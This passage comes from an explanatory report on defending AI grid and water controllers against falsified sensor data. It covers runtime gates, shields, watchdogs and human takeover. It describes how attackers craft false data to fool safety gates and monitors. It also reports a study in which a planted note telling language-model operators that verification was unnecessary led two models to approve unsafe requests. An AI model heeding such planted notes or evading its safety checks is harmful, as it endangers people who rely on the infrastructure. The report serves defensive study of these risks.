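The study also provides a useful way to measure the effects of false alarms and missed attacks separately. Lakshminarayana and colleagues compare the real detector with an imaginary one that never misses an attack or raises a false alarm. To measure the effect of false alarms, they run both without an attack, so any extra error with the real detector comes from needless corrections. To measure the effect of misses, they run both under the most damaging attack they can calculate. They measure error in the controller's estimate rather than money,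 but a utility could apply the same method to its own costs.

How sensitive the detector should be depends on how accurate the correction is. If the correction removes exactly the false part of a reading, it removes nothing when there is no attack, so a false alarm is harmless and the detector can be very sensitive. A crude correction distorts accurate readings, so every false alarm does harm. The assumed attacker knows the whole system and can change its sensor readings at will. Few attackers would be able to do both, but a defence that holds up against this one should also hold up against a less capable attacker using the same kind of attack.

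### Expected cost or worst case?

If the probabilities are unreliable, a utility can still estimate them and choose the action with the lowest expected cost, as the threshold rule does. It can also ignore them and prepare for the worst case. A compromise is to choose the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the extra cost of an action compared with the best action in the same situation.

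The power line shows how much this matters. The next table gives the yearly cost of two policies.

| Policy | No attack | Detection falls to 50% | False alarms rise to 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every alarm | £50m | £140m | £210m | £10m |
| Ignore every alarm | £200m | £200m | £200m | £150m |

Ignoring every alarm has the better worst case, a cost of £200 million, so choosing by worst case leads to complete complacency even though it seems the most cautious method. Minimising the largest regret instead means acting on every alarm, because doing so is never more than £10 million worse than ignoring them. Acting also has the lower expected cost unless the utility is almost certain to face a flood of false alarms. If the only possibilities were a flood and no attack, ignoring alarms would be cheaper on average only if the probability of a flood were above about 94%.

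The worst-case result also depends on which cases the utility includes. Ignoring alarms costs £200 million only if the number of real dangers stays at 100. An attacker who notices that nobody responds might cause 200, which would raise the cost to £400 million. Acting on every alarm would cost about £220 million, even with the extra false alarms.

Including the most extreme cases can make the controller overreact. If the utility treated every missed overload as the possible start of GovAI's $100 billion blackout, the threshold would be so close to zero that the controller would redispatch at every check, which would cost £4 billion a year. Weighting the catastrophe by its probability gives a more sensible answer. If one missed overload in a million led to such a blackout, it would add $100,000 to the average cost of a miss. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor reason to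 take costly measures aimed specifically at it.

British electricity planners use versions of both approaches. The system operator calculates the risk from changes in the grid's frequency as probability times impact, and weighs it against the cost of reducing it. As one precaution, it pays for redispatch so that the grid always has enough inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning machines that slows changes in frequency. In 2025, the operator proposed lowering the required minimum by 15%, which it estimated would save £96 million a year.

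Ofgem asked an independent engineer to check the proposal. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO’s frequency containment provisions*, supported the general approach and broadly agreed that the grid could save money without taking on too much risk. But he found that the operator had not explained its evidence, including how likely different disturbances were, clearly enough to give others full confidence. Nine of the 15 responses to Ofgem's consultation opposed the change. If specialists can disagree this much about equipment failures, for which there are records, they will find it even harder to agree on the probability of a cyberattack.

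When deciding how much generating capacity to secure years ahead, the same operator minimises the largest regret. It prices too little capacity at the value of lost load and too much at the cost of building new plant. Britain's official standard allows supply to fall short for an average of three hours a year. According to the UK energy ministry's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (DESNZ, 2026), the regret method has led to more capacity than that standard requires. The panel also notes that both prices are more than ten years old and wants the government to update them.

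### Who pays for the mistake?

The person or company that sets a controller's threshold may not bear the consequences of both failures. The DESNZ panel points out that a blackout would do some damage to the system operator's reputation, but the operator pays nothing for excess capacity. The panel therefore expects the operator to tend to buy too much, although it has seen no evidence that the operator has substantially exploited its position.

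A utility could have the opposite incentive. Suppose the owner of the overloaded line pays the full £40,000 for every needless redispatch, but only £200,000 in compensation when customers lose £2 million worth of electricity. The owner's threshold for acting is then 40,000 / 240,000, or about 17%. An ordinary alarm has only an 8.7% chance of being real, so the owner would save money by ignoring every alarm, even without an attack.

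A learned controller can acquire the same bias through its reward. If the reward counts the full cost of every redispatch but only a tenth of customers' losses, training will favour a controller that waits too long. The reverse weighting will favour one that acts too readily. A safety gate that wrongly blocks a necessary action does the same harm as a miss, so the gate's errors need to be weighted as carefully as those of the controller it checks.

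## Which safeguards limit what a misled controller can do?

A utility that cannot stop every attack can still limit the damage a misled controller does. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) treats securing a model and containing one that misbehaves as different problems. Access controls and clean training data help secure a model, but a model that nobody has tampered with can still give the wrong order.

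Containment also avoids the need to verify the controller completely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach and recommends restricting the controller's authority instead, so that it acts freely only while the conditions that keep it safe still hold. Most safeguards of this kind check the controller's actions, so they are better at preventing overreaction than complacency.

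### Limits on the size and speed of actions

The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit on how large an action may be, how quickly it may change or how often it may reverse. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, recommends setting safe operating bounds for equipment that AI helps to run.

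In the earlier example of a grid that suddenly fell 100 MW short, doubled readings caused growing swings that reached 299 MW by the sixth step. If each correction is limited to 60 MW, the swings settle at about 30 MW in either direction. When the readings are accurate, however, the limit slows recovery. The first correction leaves the grid 40 MW short instead of 10 MW over, and it takes a second correction to come within 4 MW.

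A limit that curbs overreaction by slowing the controller down can cause a complacent failure in a real emergency. For example, a controller allowed to disconnect at most 5% of customers cannot prevent a collapse if doing so requires disconnecting 10%. Limits also don't stop harmful actions that fall within them, such as charging a battery when electricity is most expensive. They need to be in the equipment or in a separate device, because an attacker who can change the controller's settings could also change any limits stored there.

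### Protection that acts by itself

Relays and pressure-relief valves limit both failures. A relay disconnects an overloaded line whether the controller ignored the overload or caused it. But it protects the equipment rather than the supply to customers, and setting it to disconnect the line at a lower load reduces the capacity available in normal operation. If a relay disconnected the example line at 90 MW instead of somewhere above 100, the operator would have to leave at least a tenth of the line's capacity unused all year.

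### A simple backup controller

The simplex design acts before a protective device has to. It pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple backup that engineers can prove is safe. At every step, a decision module compares the plant's condition with a safety boundary and hands control to the backup before the plant crosses it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this abrupt switch with filters that gradually adjust the main controller's commands.

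The module has to switch while the backup can still recover the situation. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, calculate that point with a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the plant's state that is negative wherever the plant is unsafe. Once h is positive, it stays positive for as long as the backup is in control, so a positive value means that the backup can still keep the plant safe. The module predicts h one step ahead, assuming the main controller's proposed action goes through, and switches if

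predicted h − largest possible prediction error ≤ 0

It also switches if one step could carry the plant outside its permitted range, because the error bound no longer holds there.

Damare and colleagues tested the design on a simulated microgrid, where a neural network had to keep the voltage of a solar installation within 3% of its target. The backup was a droop controller, a conventional type that corrects in proportion to the error. When the researchers replaced the neural network with a controller that steadily raised the voltage, the module switched to the backup about three time steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the limit.

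A search from 100,000 starting states then found between five and eight small input changes that would make the neural network fail in each of three microgrid layouts. All of them broke the voltage limit when the network ran alone, but none did when the module could switch to the backup. The backup usually returned control within a few hundredths of a second.

The loss of efficiency was small. In one layout, the backup took 102 milliseconds to bring the voltage to its target, compared with 68 for the neural network, and its remaining error was about four times as large. But this affected the grid only while the backup was in control, and in 100 ordinary runs the module never switched to it.

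A simplex design can catch a complacent failure because its safety module runs even when the main controller issues no commands. It also stops any overreaction that would carry the plant across the safety boundary. It does not block wasteful actions that stay within the boundary, such as a needless redispatch that causes no overload.

A backup controller simple enough to verify may also perform poorly. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace proving in advance that the backup is safe, which allows more capable backups. Its case studies were groups of robots and aircraft, not infrastructure.

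### When the monitor's readings are false

Damare and colleagues' decision module had accurate information about the plant. If an attacker also falsifies the module's readings, the module may never switch, or it may switch when nothing is wrong.

Suppose two meters measure the example line, one showing 85 MW and the other 108 MW. If the attacker could have falsified either one, the two readings cannot establish whether the line is overloaded. A third meter resolves this if only one of the three is false, because the two accurate meters will agree. Al-Eryani proves the general case for a monitor without measurement noise. To withstand an attacker who controls q measurement channels, the monitor must still be able to determine whether the plant is safe after losing any 2q channels.

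The number is 2q because two different attacks can produce the same readings. For example, a safe state and a dangerous one may differ only in the readings of two meters. An attacker can change the first meter to its dangerous value in the safe state, or the second meter to its safe value in the dangerous state. The monitor receives the same pair of readings either way, so any monitor, however sophisticated, must either interrupt a safe plant or miss a dangerous one.

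A monitor can guard against complacency by switching whenever any state consistent with the readings would be unsafe. This makes overreaction more likely, because an attacker who can bring the readings close to the safety boundary can force a switch at will.

Protecting a few sensors can help more than adding many ordinary ones. In Al-Eryani's example of a mobile phone network, three counters that the attacker could not influence allowed the monitor to withstand six corrupted channels instead of two. The monitor also doesn't need a full picture of the network, only enough information to determine whether the safety limit is at risk.

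### Shields that filter actions

A shield checks each action the learned controller chooses and replaces any that would break a limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield on a simulated 14-bus grid. The shield simulated each action one step ahead and, if any line would exceed 98% of its limit, replaced the action with doing nothing for that step.

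The test cut a power line at the start and lasted up to 200 steps. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival time, but lines still became overloaded, probably because a veto cannot relieve an existing overload. The two-level controller, whose upper level chose from a short list of simple actions, rarely needed the shield, so much of its success must have come from its design rather than the vetoes.

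The veto rule could make an emergency worse. Suppose the example line carries 130 MW and the controller proposes an action that would lower this to 105 MW. The shield would block the action because 105 MW is still over the limit, leaving the line at 130 MW. It would allow the action if it instead compared the result with that of doing nothing.

Malik's study was small and involved no attacker. On a larger 118-bus grid, every version, including the one without a shield, survived all 200 steps, so that test can't show which was safest. Adding only a shield there raised the highest line loading from 88% to 91%. Shields limit overreaction, but a strict one can reduce efficiency and prevent the controller from correcting a problem in stages.

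### Simulating an action before release

A simulation gate applies the same idea to a language-model operator. The model proposes a command, software simulates its effect on the grid, and the command reaches the equipment only if it passes the simulation. Rafy (2026) built such a gate for a 14-bus grid in *TwinGridShield*. It blocks any command that would split the network, overload a line, push a generator past its limits or disconnect too many customers.

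Rafy tested the gate with random commands instead of ones from a real language model. In 500 trials that imitated an attack, 421 commands were unsafe. A filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 of them through, while the gate released none. The gate has an advantage over text filters because it checks what a command would do, regardless of how an attacker persuaded the model.

But the zero rate shows only that the gate applied its own rules correctly, because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which commands were unsafe. When the electricity demand at each bus differed from the gate's figures by up to 20%, the gate approved 5.6% of the unsafe commands. When the lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, it approved 30%.

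The check took less than a millisecond on this small grid and blocked no safe commands. A safety margin would catch more unsafe commands when the model is wrong, but would also block some safe ones. The gate replaces a blocked command with no action and alerts a person or a separate controller. This prevents overreaction but could cause complacency. If an emergency required disconnecting more customers than the gate allows, the gate would block the remedy.

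### Why agreement may prove nothing

Rafy did not design these errors to fool the gate, but an attacker can choose errors that make a dangerous action look safe to both the controller and the gate. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, calls this a shared-evidence failure. If the controller and the gate rely on the same false data about the grid, the gate's approval adds no independent assurance.

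Xia's November 2026 study tested the problem on a simulated 123-bus distribution network with 26 solar installations. The network's operator had restricted how much power some installations could export. Exporting more raises the local voltage, which had to stay within 5% of normal. The study covered 1,654 requests to relax the export restrictions, all deliberately close to the voltage limit. It used one simulation for the true grid and another for the operator's incomplete view of it.

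The ordinary gate added the predicted rise to the estimated voltage and approved the request if the total was within the limit. It also ran the residual test for bad data. The attacker falsified only the data from the solar installations. Few other measurements provide a close check on those data, so the attacker could lower the estimated voltage without setting off the test.

Xia's gate adds a check that uses customers' electricity meters, which report through a separate channel:

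separate meter reading + predicted rise ≤ voltage limit

Suppose the true voltage is 104.2% of normal, the attacker has lowered the estimate to 103%, and the request would add 1.5 percentage points. The ordinary gate calculates 104.5%, which is below the 105% limit, and approves the request. The new check calculates 105.7% and rejects it.

The gate takes readings from four meters where the voltage is predicted to rise most. It then carries out a quarter to a half of the request to check whether the voltage responds as predicted. The table compares this gate with others during the attack (first results column) and in ordinary operation (second).

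| Gate | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| New check, but with the solar installations' own readings | 82% | 18% |
| Separate meters, only compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Xia's gate | 3.1% | 22% |

Margins worked badly because an attacker who knew the margin could aim just inside it. Repeating the request for readings from the solar installations failed because the attacker could send the same false values again. Comparing the separate meters with the estimate helped only somewhat, because the attacker could keep the difference small enough to pass as meter error.

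None of the requests that Xia's gate wrongly approved would have taken the voltage more than half a percentage point past the limit. Its 22% rejection rate comes from a difficult set of requests, in which every safe one was within 1% of the limit. The gate would almost never reject a safe request further from the limit, so a utility could reserve it for close cases. When the gate rejects a safe request, the grid leaves some solar power unused.

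More meters make the gate safer but more restrictive. Going from one meter to 16 cut the share of unsafe requests the gate approved from 19% to 0.2%, but raised the share of safe requests it rejected from 11% to 37%.

How the gate uses the extra readings also matters. Xia fed the same four readings into the state estimation software and set the estimator and the direct check to reject similar shares of safe requests. The estimator approved 32% of the unsafe requests, while the direct check approved 8%. The estimator blended the genuine readings with the false ones, which removed only about a sixth of the error the attacker introduced. Giving all the solar data much less weight reduced the estimator's approval of unsafe requests to about 10%, but the utility would have to know in advance which data to distrust.

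### Attacks adapted to the gate

Xia then let the attacker adapt to each gate. The separate meters still gave the true voltage, but the gate's prediction of the rise depended partly on data from the solar installations. The attacker distorted that prediction and got 87% of unsafe requests through.

Xia closed this gap by calculating the rise from the operator's own commands. Adapted attacks then got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% when the extra readings went into the estimator. The 20% figure is a better guide than 3.1% to how well the gate works against a determined attacker, but it comes from a search through a limited set of attacks, and a different attack might get more requests through.

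Ordinary mistakes in the utility's records were also hard to catch. When the records placed a solar installation on the wrong phase, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and Xia's gate approved 12%. The meters were on a separate channel, but the gate needed the same faulty records to interpret their readings.

The simulation covered one network under steady conditions. Requesting readings from customers' meters takes minutes, so this gate would be too slow for the emergency load shedding described earlier, which has to work within seconds.

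### Would a language model check for itself?

Xia also gave the decisions to three language-model operators, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. They could consult the estimate, simulate the request, read the separate meters and carry out part of the request as a trial. Under the false data, a simple program that trusted the estimate approved every unsafe request. The language models nearly always read the meters, and without a gate, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests broke the voltage limit.

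A planted note saying that verification was unnecessary weakened this habit. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. Errors in the phase records led to five more violations among 69 unsafe requests. Applying Xia's gate to the models' decisions prevented seven of these eight violations and caused no new ones.

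The models' caution also meant that in safe cases without an attack, they released only 68–76% of the requested solar power, while the trusting program with the gate released 96%. Adding the gate to the models' decisions reduced the share released by at most another four percentage points.

In a further trial, Haiku and Sonnet could choose whether to call the gate as a tool. Haiku called it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making the gate compulsory did not reduce violations, because almost all of the remaining ones were requests that the gate had wrongly approved. The requirement did reduce the safe power released, by five points for Haiku and two for Sonnet.

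A compulsory gate matters more when the operator would otherwise skip it. Under false data, a program that never called the gate broke the limit on all 52 unsafe requests. Once the gate was compulsory, the program broke the limit on none of them, but it also released no solar power. The trials used one company's models, and the attackers did not adapt to the models' own checks, so a compulsory gate could matter more with another model or with a message tailored to those checks.

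### What if the controller does nothing?

Xia's gate runs only when it receives a request, so it can't catch a misled controller that proposes nothing. Rafy's gate partly avoids this by treating "no action" as a command. If a language model proposes no action while the simulation shows an overloaded line, the proposal fails the check and the gate alerts a person. But the gate can't supply a fix, and false readings could also keep the overload from appearing in the simulation.

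A watchdog is a separate device or program that responds when something expected fails to happen. The simplest kind is a timer that the controller must keep resetting. If the controller crashes, the timer runs out and triggers an alarm or a preset action. A misled controller keeps resetting the timer, so a watchdog meant to catch complacency must also monitor the physical process.

For the overloaded line, a temperature sensor on the metal could report to a watchdog with its own communication link. The control room in the earlier example had eight minutes to start redispatch, so the watchdog could raise an alarm after five minutes if the line was too hot and nobody had ordered relief, then order a preset redispatch three minutes later. CISA suggests checking AI output against alternative sources such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and human senses.

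The preset action needs as much thought as the alarm. Rafy's and Malik's systems both fall back on doing nothing, which suits a stable grid but not one that is already overloaded. A water plant that stopped dosing whenever its controller failed would soon send out unsafe water. It could instead use a fixed rule to set the dose from the water flow until someone has checked the sensors. Emergency load shedding could fall back on relays that measure the grid's frequency themselves.

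A watchdog produces its own false alarms, and an attacker who can trip it can trigger its preset action. Under the cost-based threshold from the previous section, it is therefore better to start with a cheap precaution, such as asking a power station to stand ready, and take costlier action only if independent readings still show danger.

These safeguards are less common than they need to be. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI agents in power systems, communication networks and two other fields. It found too little monitoring during operation and a lack of safety guarantees under attack in all four fields.

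### Training against attacks

Adversarial training tries to make the controller harder to mislead. In the tests described earlier, it eliminated voltage violations in Chung and Zhang's simulation and greatly extended how long a contest-winning controller kept its grid running. It can reduce either complacency or overreaction, but only if the training includes attacks that cause that failure. A controller trained only against attacks that hide danger could learn to act on weak evidence and become easier to provoke into overreacting.

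Damare and colleagues retrained their neural network each time an attack made the backup take over. When the backup stayed in control only briefly, the retrained network still failed in some of the attacked states. With more time to retrain, it succeeded in all of them and also settled slightly faster in ordinary operation. But it was tested on the same attacked states it had been retrained on, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle new attacks.

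One safeguard is to train the controller against an attacker that also learns. In *The Adversarial Resilience Learning Architecture for AI-based Modelling, Exploration, and Operation*, Veith, Wenninghoff and Frost (2020) had an attacker and a defender train each other on a simulated city grid. The attacker earned points for forcing equipment offline, and neither program started with any knowledge of how a grid works. As the defender improves, it faces new attacks instead of a fixed list. The attacker operates equipment but does not falsify readings, so the training may not help against false data.

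In the earlier tests, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary performance and sometimes worsened it. The utility also has to repeat the training when the network or the likely attacks change.

### Keeping networks apart

Network separation makes both failures less likely by reducing an attacker's chances of reaching the controller. CISA recommends sending data out of the operational network to the AI system without giving that system lasting access back in. This prevents an attacker who takes over the AI from using it as a route to the equipment.

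A strictly one-way link from the plant to the AI limits the AI to giving advice, because it cannot send commands back. Its data may also arrive too late for fast decisions, and false readings still pass through the link along with accurate ones.

Separation can also have unnoticed gaps. The attacks on Poland's energy sector in December 2025 included one on a heat-and-power plant serving about 50,000 people. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's national cyber-incident team, CERT Polska, found that the attackers got in through a private mobile network connecting energy sites. The network's settings let devices at different sites contact one another, a common configuration in Poland.

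The attack stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. Staff first suspected a mistake by contractors but restored the controllers from backups, and customers kept their heat and electricity. CERT Polska now advises plants to treat a private network they don't control as no more trustworthy than the internet.

### Losing efficiency instead of service

Graceful degradation means giving up the least important functions first so that the essential service continues. CISA recommends deciding in advance when an AI system's performance is bad enough to switch to conventional automation or manual operation.

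For the example line, the operator could replace a misled controller with a fixed rule that keeps the flow below 90 MW instead of 100. If moving each megawatt-hour of generation elsewhere costs an extra £40, the unused 10 MW would cost up to £400 an hour, or £9,600 a day. That is far less than the cost of a £2 million power cut, but too expensive to keep up for a year. The utility also has to maintain and test the conventional controls while the AI is working well, or they may not be ready when needed.

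The Polish attacks show how much such safeguards can preserve. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes purely destructive attacks, in freezing weather, on more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat-and-power plant serving almost half a million customers. The attacks disrupted communications, but electricity generation and heat supply continued, according to *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026).

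Continuing to generate was the right default that day. If a nearby line were overloaded, though, a wind farm cut off from the control room might not receive an order to produce less. Unless it had local instructions to reduce output when it lost contact, it would automatically keep generating, which would be a complacent failure.

A more selective method keeps the controller running and switches off only the sensors that seem compromised. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) combine alerts from several detectors with small test actions that help show which sensors are reporting false data. Their method outperformed existing ones, especially in long attacks, but they tested it only on balancing a pendulum. On a real network, an attacker might try to make accurate sensors look compromised, and each sensor the controller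 switches off leaves fewer to check the rest against.

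## Can human operators catch the mistake and take over?

A common answer to worries about AI control is that a person stays in charge. This helps only if the person notices that the controller is wrong and has enough time and skill to take over.

### Why people stop checking

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less because it is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the gauges for faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch the faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed the same through four 30-minute sessions for some volunteers and switched between high and low every 10 minutes for others.

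Volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults it missed, while those whose system's reliability kept changing caught about 82%. In a second experiment, volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they were very good at catching the missed faults whether or not the system's reliability changed.

The automation's errors in this experiment were complacent failures, and people who had grown used to it missed two-thirds of them. The participants were volunteers in a simulator, not trained grid staff, so the percentages may not apply to real operators. But the condition in which people did worst resembles a control room where the assistant has behaved consistently for months and the person watching it has other work to do. One possible remedy is to plant simulated errors now and then, so that staff who check the assistant sometimes find something.

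Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop answering alarms that are usually false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had people work on another task while receiving alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of them answered roughly as often as the alarms were genuine, so people whose alarms were genuine a quarter of the time ignored about three-quarters of them. The others answered nearly every alarm or nearly none.

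On the power line from the earlier cost example, an alarm had an 8.7% chance of being real. Staff with this habit would answer 8.7% of alarms and deal with only about 8 of the year's 100 dangers. If an attacker raised the false-alarm rate to 5%, staff would deal with about two. The experiment did not test alarms this unreliable, and people may answer more often when a miss costs £2 million, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

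Operators' habits of trusting the controller and ignoring alarms make the controller's own failures worse. An operator who has approved hundreds of sensible redispatches is likely to approve a needless one. If the controller wrongly does nothing, a watchdog could raise an alarm, but an operator tired of false alarms may ignore it. An attacker could exploit complacency by leaving the controller alone until staff trust it.

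Even people who are paying close attention can misunderstand what they see. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, the crew believed the cooling system was fully pressurised when it was losing coolant. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crew believed this for nearly 138 minutes despite evidence against it. In the paper's simulation, which used language models to play the crew, the delay was 134.8 minutes. That match is weak evidence that such simulations can predict human behaviour, because a hidden moderator program corrected the simulated crew whenever it recovered in a historically implausible way. The accident itself is better evidence that a crew can believe a wrong explanation for longer than many emergencies allow.

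### How much time is there?

A person can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to check + time to decide + time for the remedy to work < time until harm

In the earlier example of an overloaded line, the control room had eight minutes to start redispatch. If the operator takes three minutes to notice the problem and six to check the readings against another source, redispatch starts a minute too late, even if the decision takes no time. If software has already gathered the independent readings and prepared the redispatch, the check might take two minutes, leaving three minutes to spare.

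The time available varies enormously between systems.

| Problem | Time until harm | What a person can do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsing voltage or a sudden drop in frequency | Seconds | Almost nothing |
| Overloaded power line | Minutes | Approve a remedy that is already prepared |
| Small, lasting frequency error | Hours | Investigate and phone other operators |
| Wrong chemical dose in drinking water | Often hours | Test the water and correct the dose |

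In the emergency voltage test described earlier, the voltage had to recover within four seconds. Nobody can read an alarm, understand it and choose which customers to disconnect that quickly. RAND, a US research organisation, says AI is creating a grid that operates second by second, much faster than human operators can respond, so decisions too fast for people to make may become more common.

Frequency control also has slower problems, such as the frozen readings that disturbed Europe's grid in 2019. Engineers had time to phone neighbouring operators, but their investigation was far too slow to prevent the frequency dip that cut off power to French factories.

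Water usually moves slowly enough for operators to step in. In 2021, an operator at a treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and immediately changed it back. The county sheriff said the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach customers. A former city manager later said the incident was probably an employee's mistake and not an attack, but the water would have taken just as long to reach customers either way.

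The Oldsmar operator saw the setting change on the screen, but a falsified chlorine reading gives no such sign, so the plant has to test the water independently to find the problem. If treated water takes at least 24 hours to reach customers, a manual test every eight hours leaves at least 16 hours to respond, even if the tampering begins just after a test. Testing only once a day might leave no time to respond.

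### Following a controller that plans ahead

Even with enough time, an operator may not understand what the controller has been doing. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, examined the moves of the best controllers in the late-2020 round of the power-network contest. Marot and several co-authors work for France's transmission operator.

In one scenario, an attack disconnected a high-voltage line at 6 a.m. Its power shifted to smaller nearby lines with little spare capacity, while demand kept rising until 10 a.m. Only the winning agent, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, kept the grid running. It took 20 actions across seven substations in four hours, some of them in sequences of three to five. Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences superhuman because people find combinations of more than three actions hard to study.

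The agent then failed under another attack that the organisers thought "a human could most probably have solved", though no human operator ran the scenario to test this. Even if they were right, a person taking over at that point would have faced a network that the agent had been rearranging all morning, with lines close to their limits and little time to work out why each connection was where it was.

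Operators would get little practice at following long sequences of actions. For each of the top three agents, more than 70% of action sequences consisted of a single change, after which the agent did nothing for a while. The long sequences came when the grid was under the most strain, so after months of ordinary shifts an operator could think the controller was easy to follow.

A simpler controller can be easier to supervise, but it may be less capable, especially under attack. One team used no machine learning to choose its actions, and its program instead simulated options from an ordered list of 200. On the contest's scale, doing nothing scores 0 and keeping the grid running throughout scores 80. The program came second in the part that varied the amount of renewable power, with 49.3 points against Baidu's 51.1. In the part with attacks, a similar program scored 41.4 against Baidu's 59.3.

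Marot and colleagues concluded that AI is better as an assistant to operators than as an autonomous controller. The contest is now six years old, and a newer agent might survive the attack that defeated Baidu's agent. It might also use longer sequences of actions, which would make it harder to supervise.

### What happens as more operators use AI?

Even if each person can supervise one AI system, many such systems may interact badly. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, simulates a grid as a game between companies that generate power and companies that buy it for groups of customers. Each company pursues its own interest, but all of them lose when supply and demand don't match. The grid's overall score is the buyers' total benefits minus the generators' costs and a penalty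 for any mismatch.

At each step, the simulation picks one company at random to change how much it produces or consumes. The company chooses each possible action with a probability proportional to

exp(T × payoff from the action)

where a larger T makes it favour the best action more strongly. The company therefore usually chooses well, but occasionally makes a poor choice. Tapia and colleagues let companies with AI choose from every possible action, while companies without it could only make changes close to their current position. They ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

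| Companies with the full range of actions | Grid's overall score |
|---|---|
| One or three of each type | Rose to about −15,000 and stayed stable |
| Six or more of each type | Rose faster, but some runs then fell towards −4.5 million |
| None, though AI users kept their other advantages | Settled at about −970,000 |

The trouble came from rare but very large mistakes by companies that had every option open. The next company to move often couldn't make up for them. In the baseline version, where every company had every option, no run recovered after settling at the bad score. Companies without AI also made mistakes, but only small ones that others could correct.

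Tapia and colleagues also tested AI that let companies act more often, lose their communications less often or choose the best action more reliably. None of these caused the same decline. According to RAND's summary for general readers, operators without AI struggled to understand the AI users' unexpected moves, but the working paper does not model confusion. Its "human" companies steadied the grid only because they moved in small steps.

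The working paper recommends human oversight or keeping AI to less critical positions. Its results more directly support limiting the size of AI actions, since no company in the game supervised another. But with every company limited, the grid settled at a lower score than when a few had the full range of actions. The model had no attacker and no line failures, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier study they based it on. The results are a reason to test how several controllers interact before connecting them, but not an estimate of how many AI users a real grid can handle.

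### Running the system by hand

If staff do catch the mistake, they may have to switch the controller off and operate the equipment themselves. In an annual survey by SANS (2026), a cybersecurity training institute, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain critical operations in manual mode for more than 48 hours. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that, of the 696 practitioners surveyed, another 34% said their organisations were partly capable and 40% did not know.

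Security chiefs were much more confident. If their business computer systems were completely compromised, 38% expected their plants to run indefinitely with the industrial systems cut off from the rest, and the other 62% expected to get by temporarily on manual controls. The two groups answered different questions, and a plant that could manage for one day but not three would fit both answers. SANS also warns that its sample of leaders was small. The 40% who did not know are more worrying than the disagreement, because they could have found out by running a drill.

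Staffing is one reason why the first two days are easier than the third. Suppose a water utility normally controls ten pumping stations from one room. To keep one person at each station around the clock, it needs

10 stations × 168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours per person = 42 people

Overtime can cover a staff shortage for a day or two. But operators also need to know which valves to turn and what a healthy pump sounds like, and AI gives them fewer chances to practise. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk.

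Drills often leave out the people who would have to take over. According to the leaders SANS surveyed, 83% of their discussion-based exercises required staff from business IT security, but only 58% required plant managers and frontline engineers and operators. SANS recommends testing plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). Finding a physical fault such as a seized valve takes a practical test, though a discussion can reveal that nobody knows who is in charge.

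Having a plan is a much lower standard than being able to carry it out for days. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running their engineering systems at reduced capacity or by hand during a cyber incident. SANS did not ask in that survey whether they could continue for 48 hours, so the drop from 56% to 15% does not mean that readiness has collapsed.

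Plants have recently needed operators who can catch mistakes and take over. Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026) reports that by early August, attackers had hit water systems in at least seven US states through industrial computers reachable from the internet. Operators lost the ability to monitor or control equipment, and some water services deteriorated.

### Human approval or automatic fallback?

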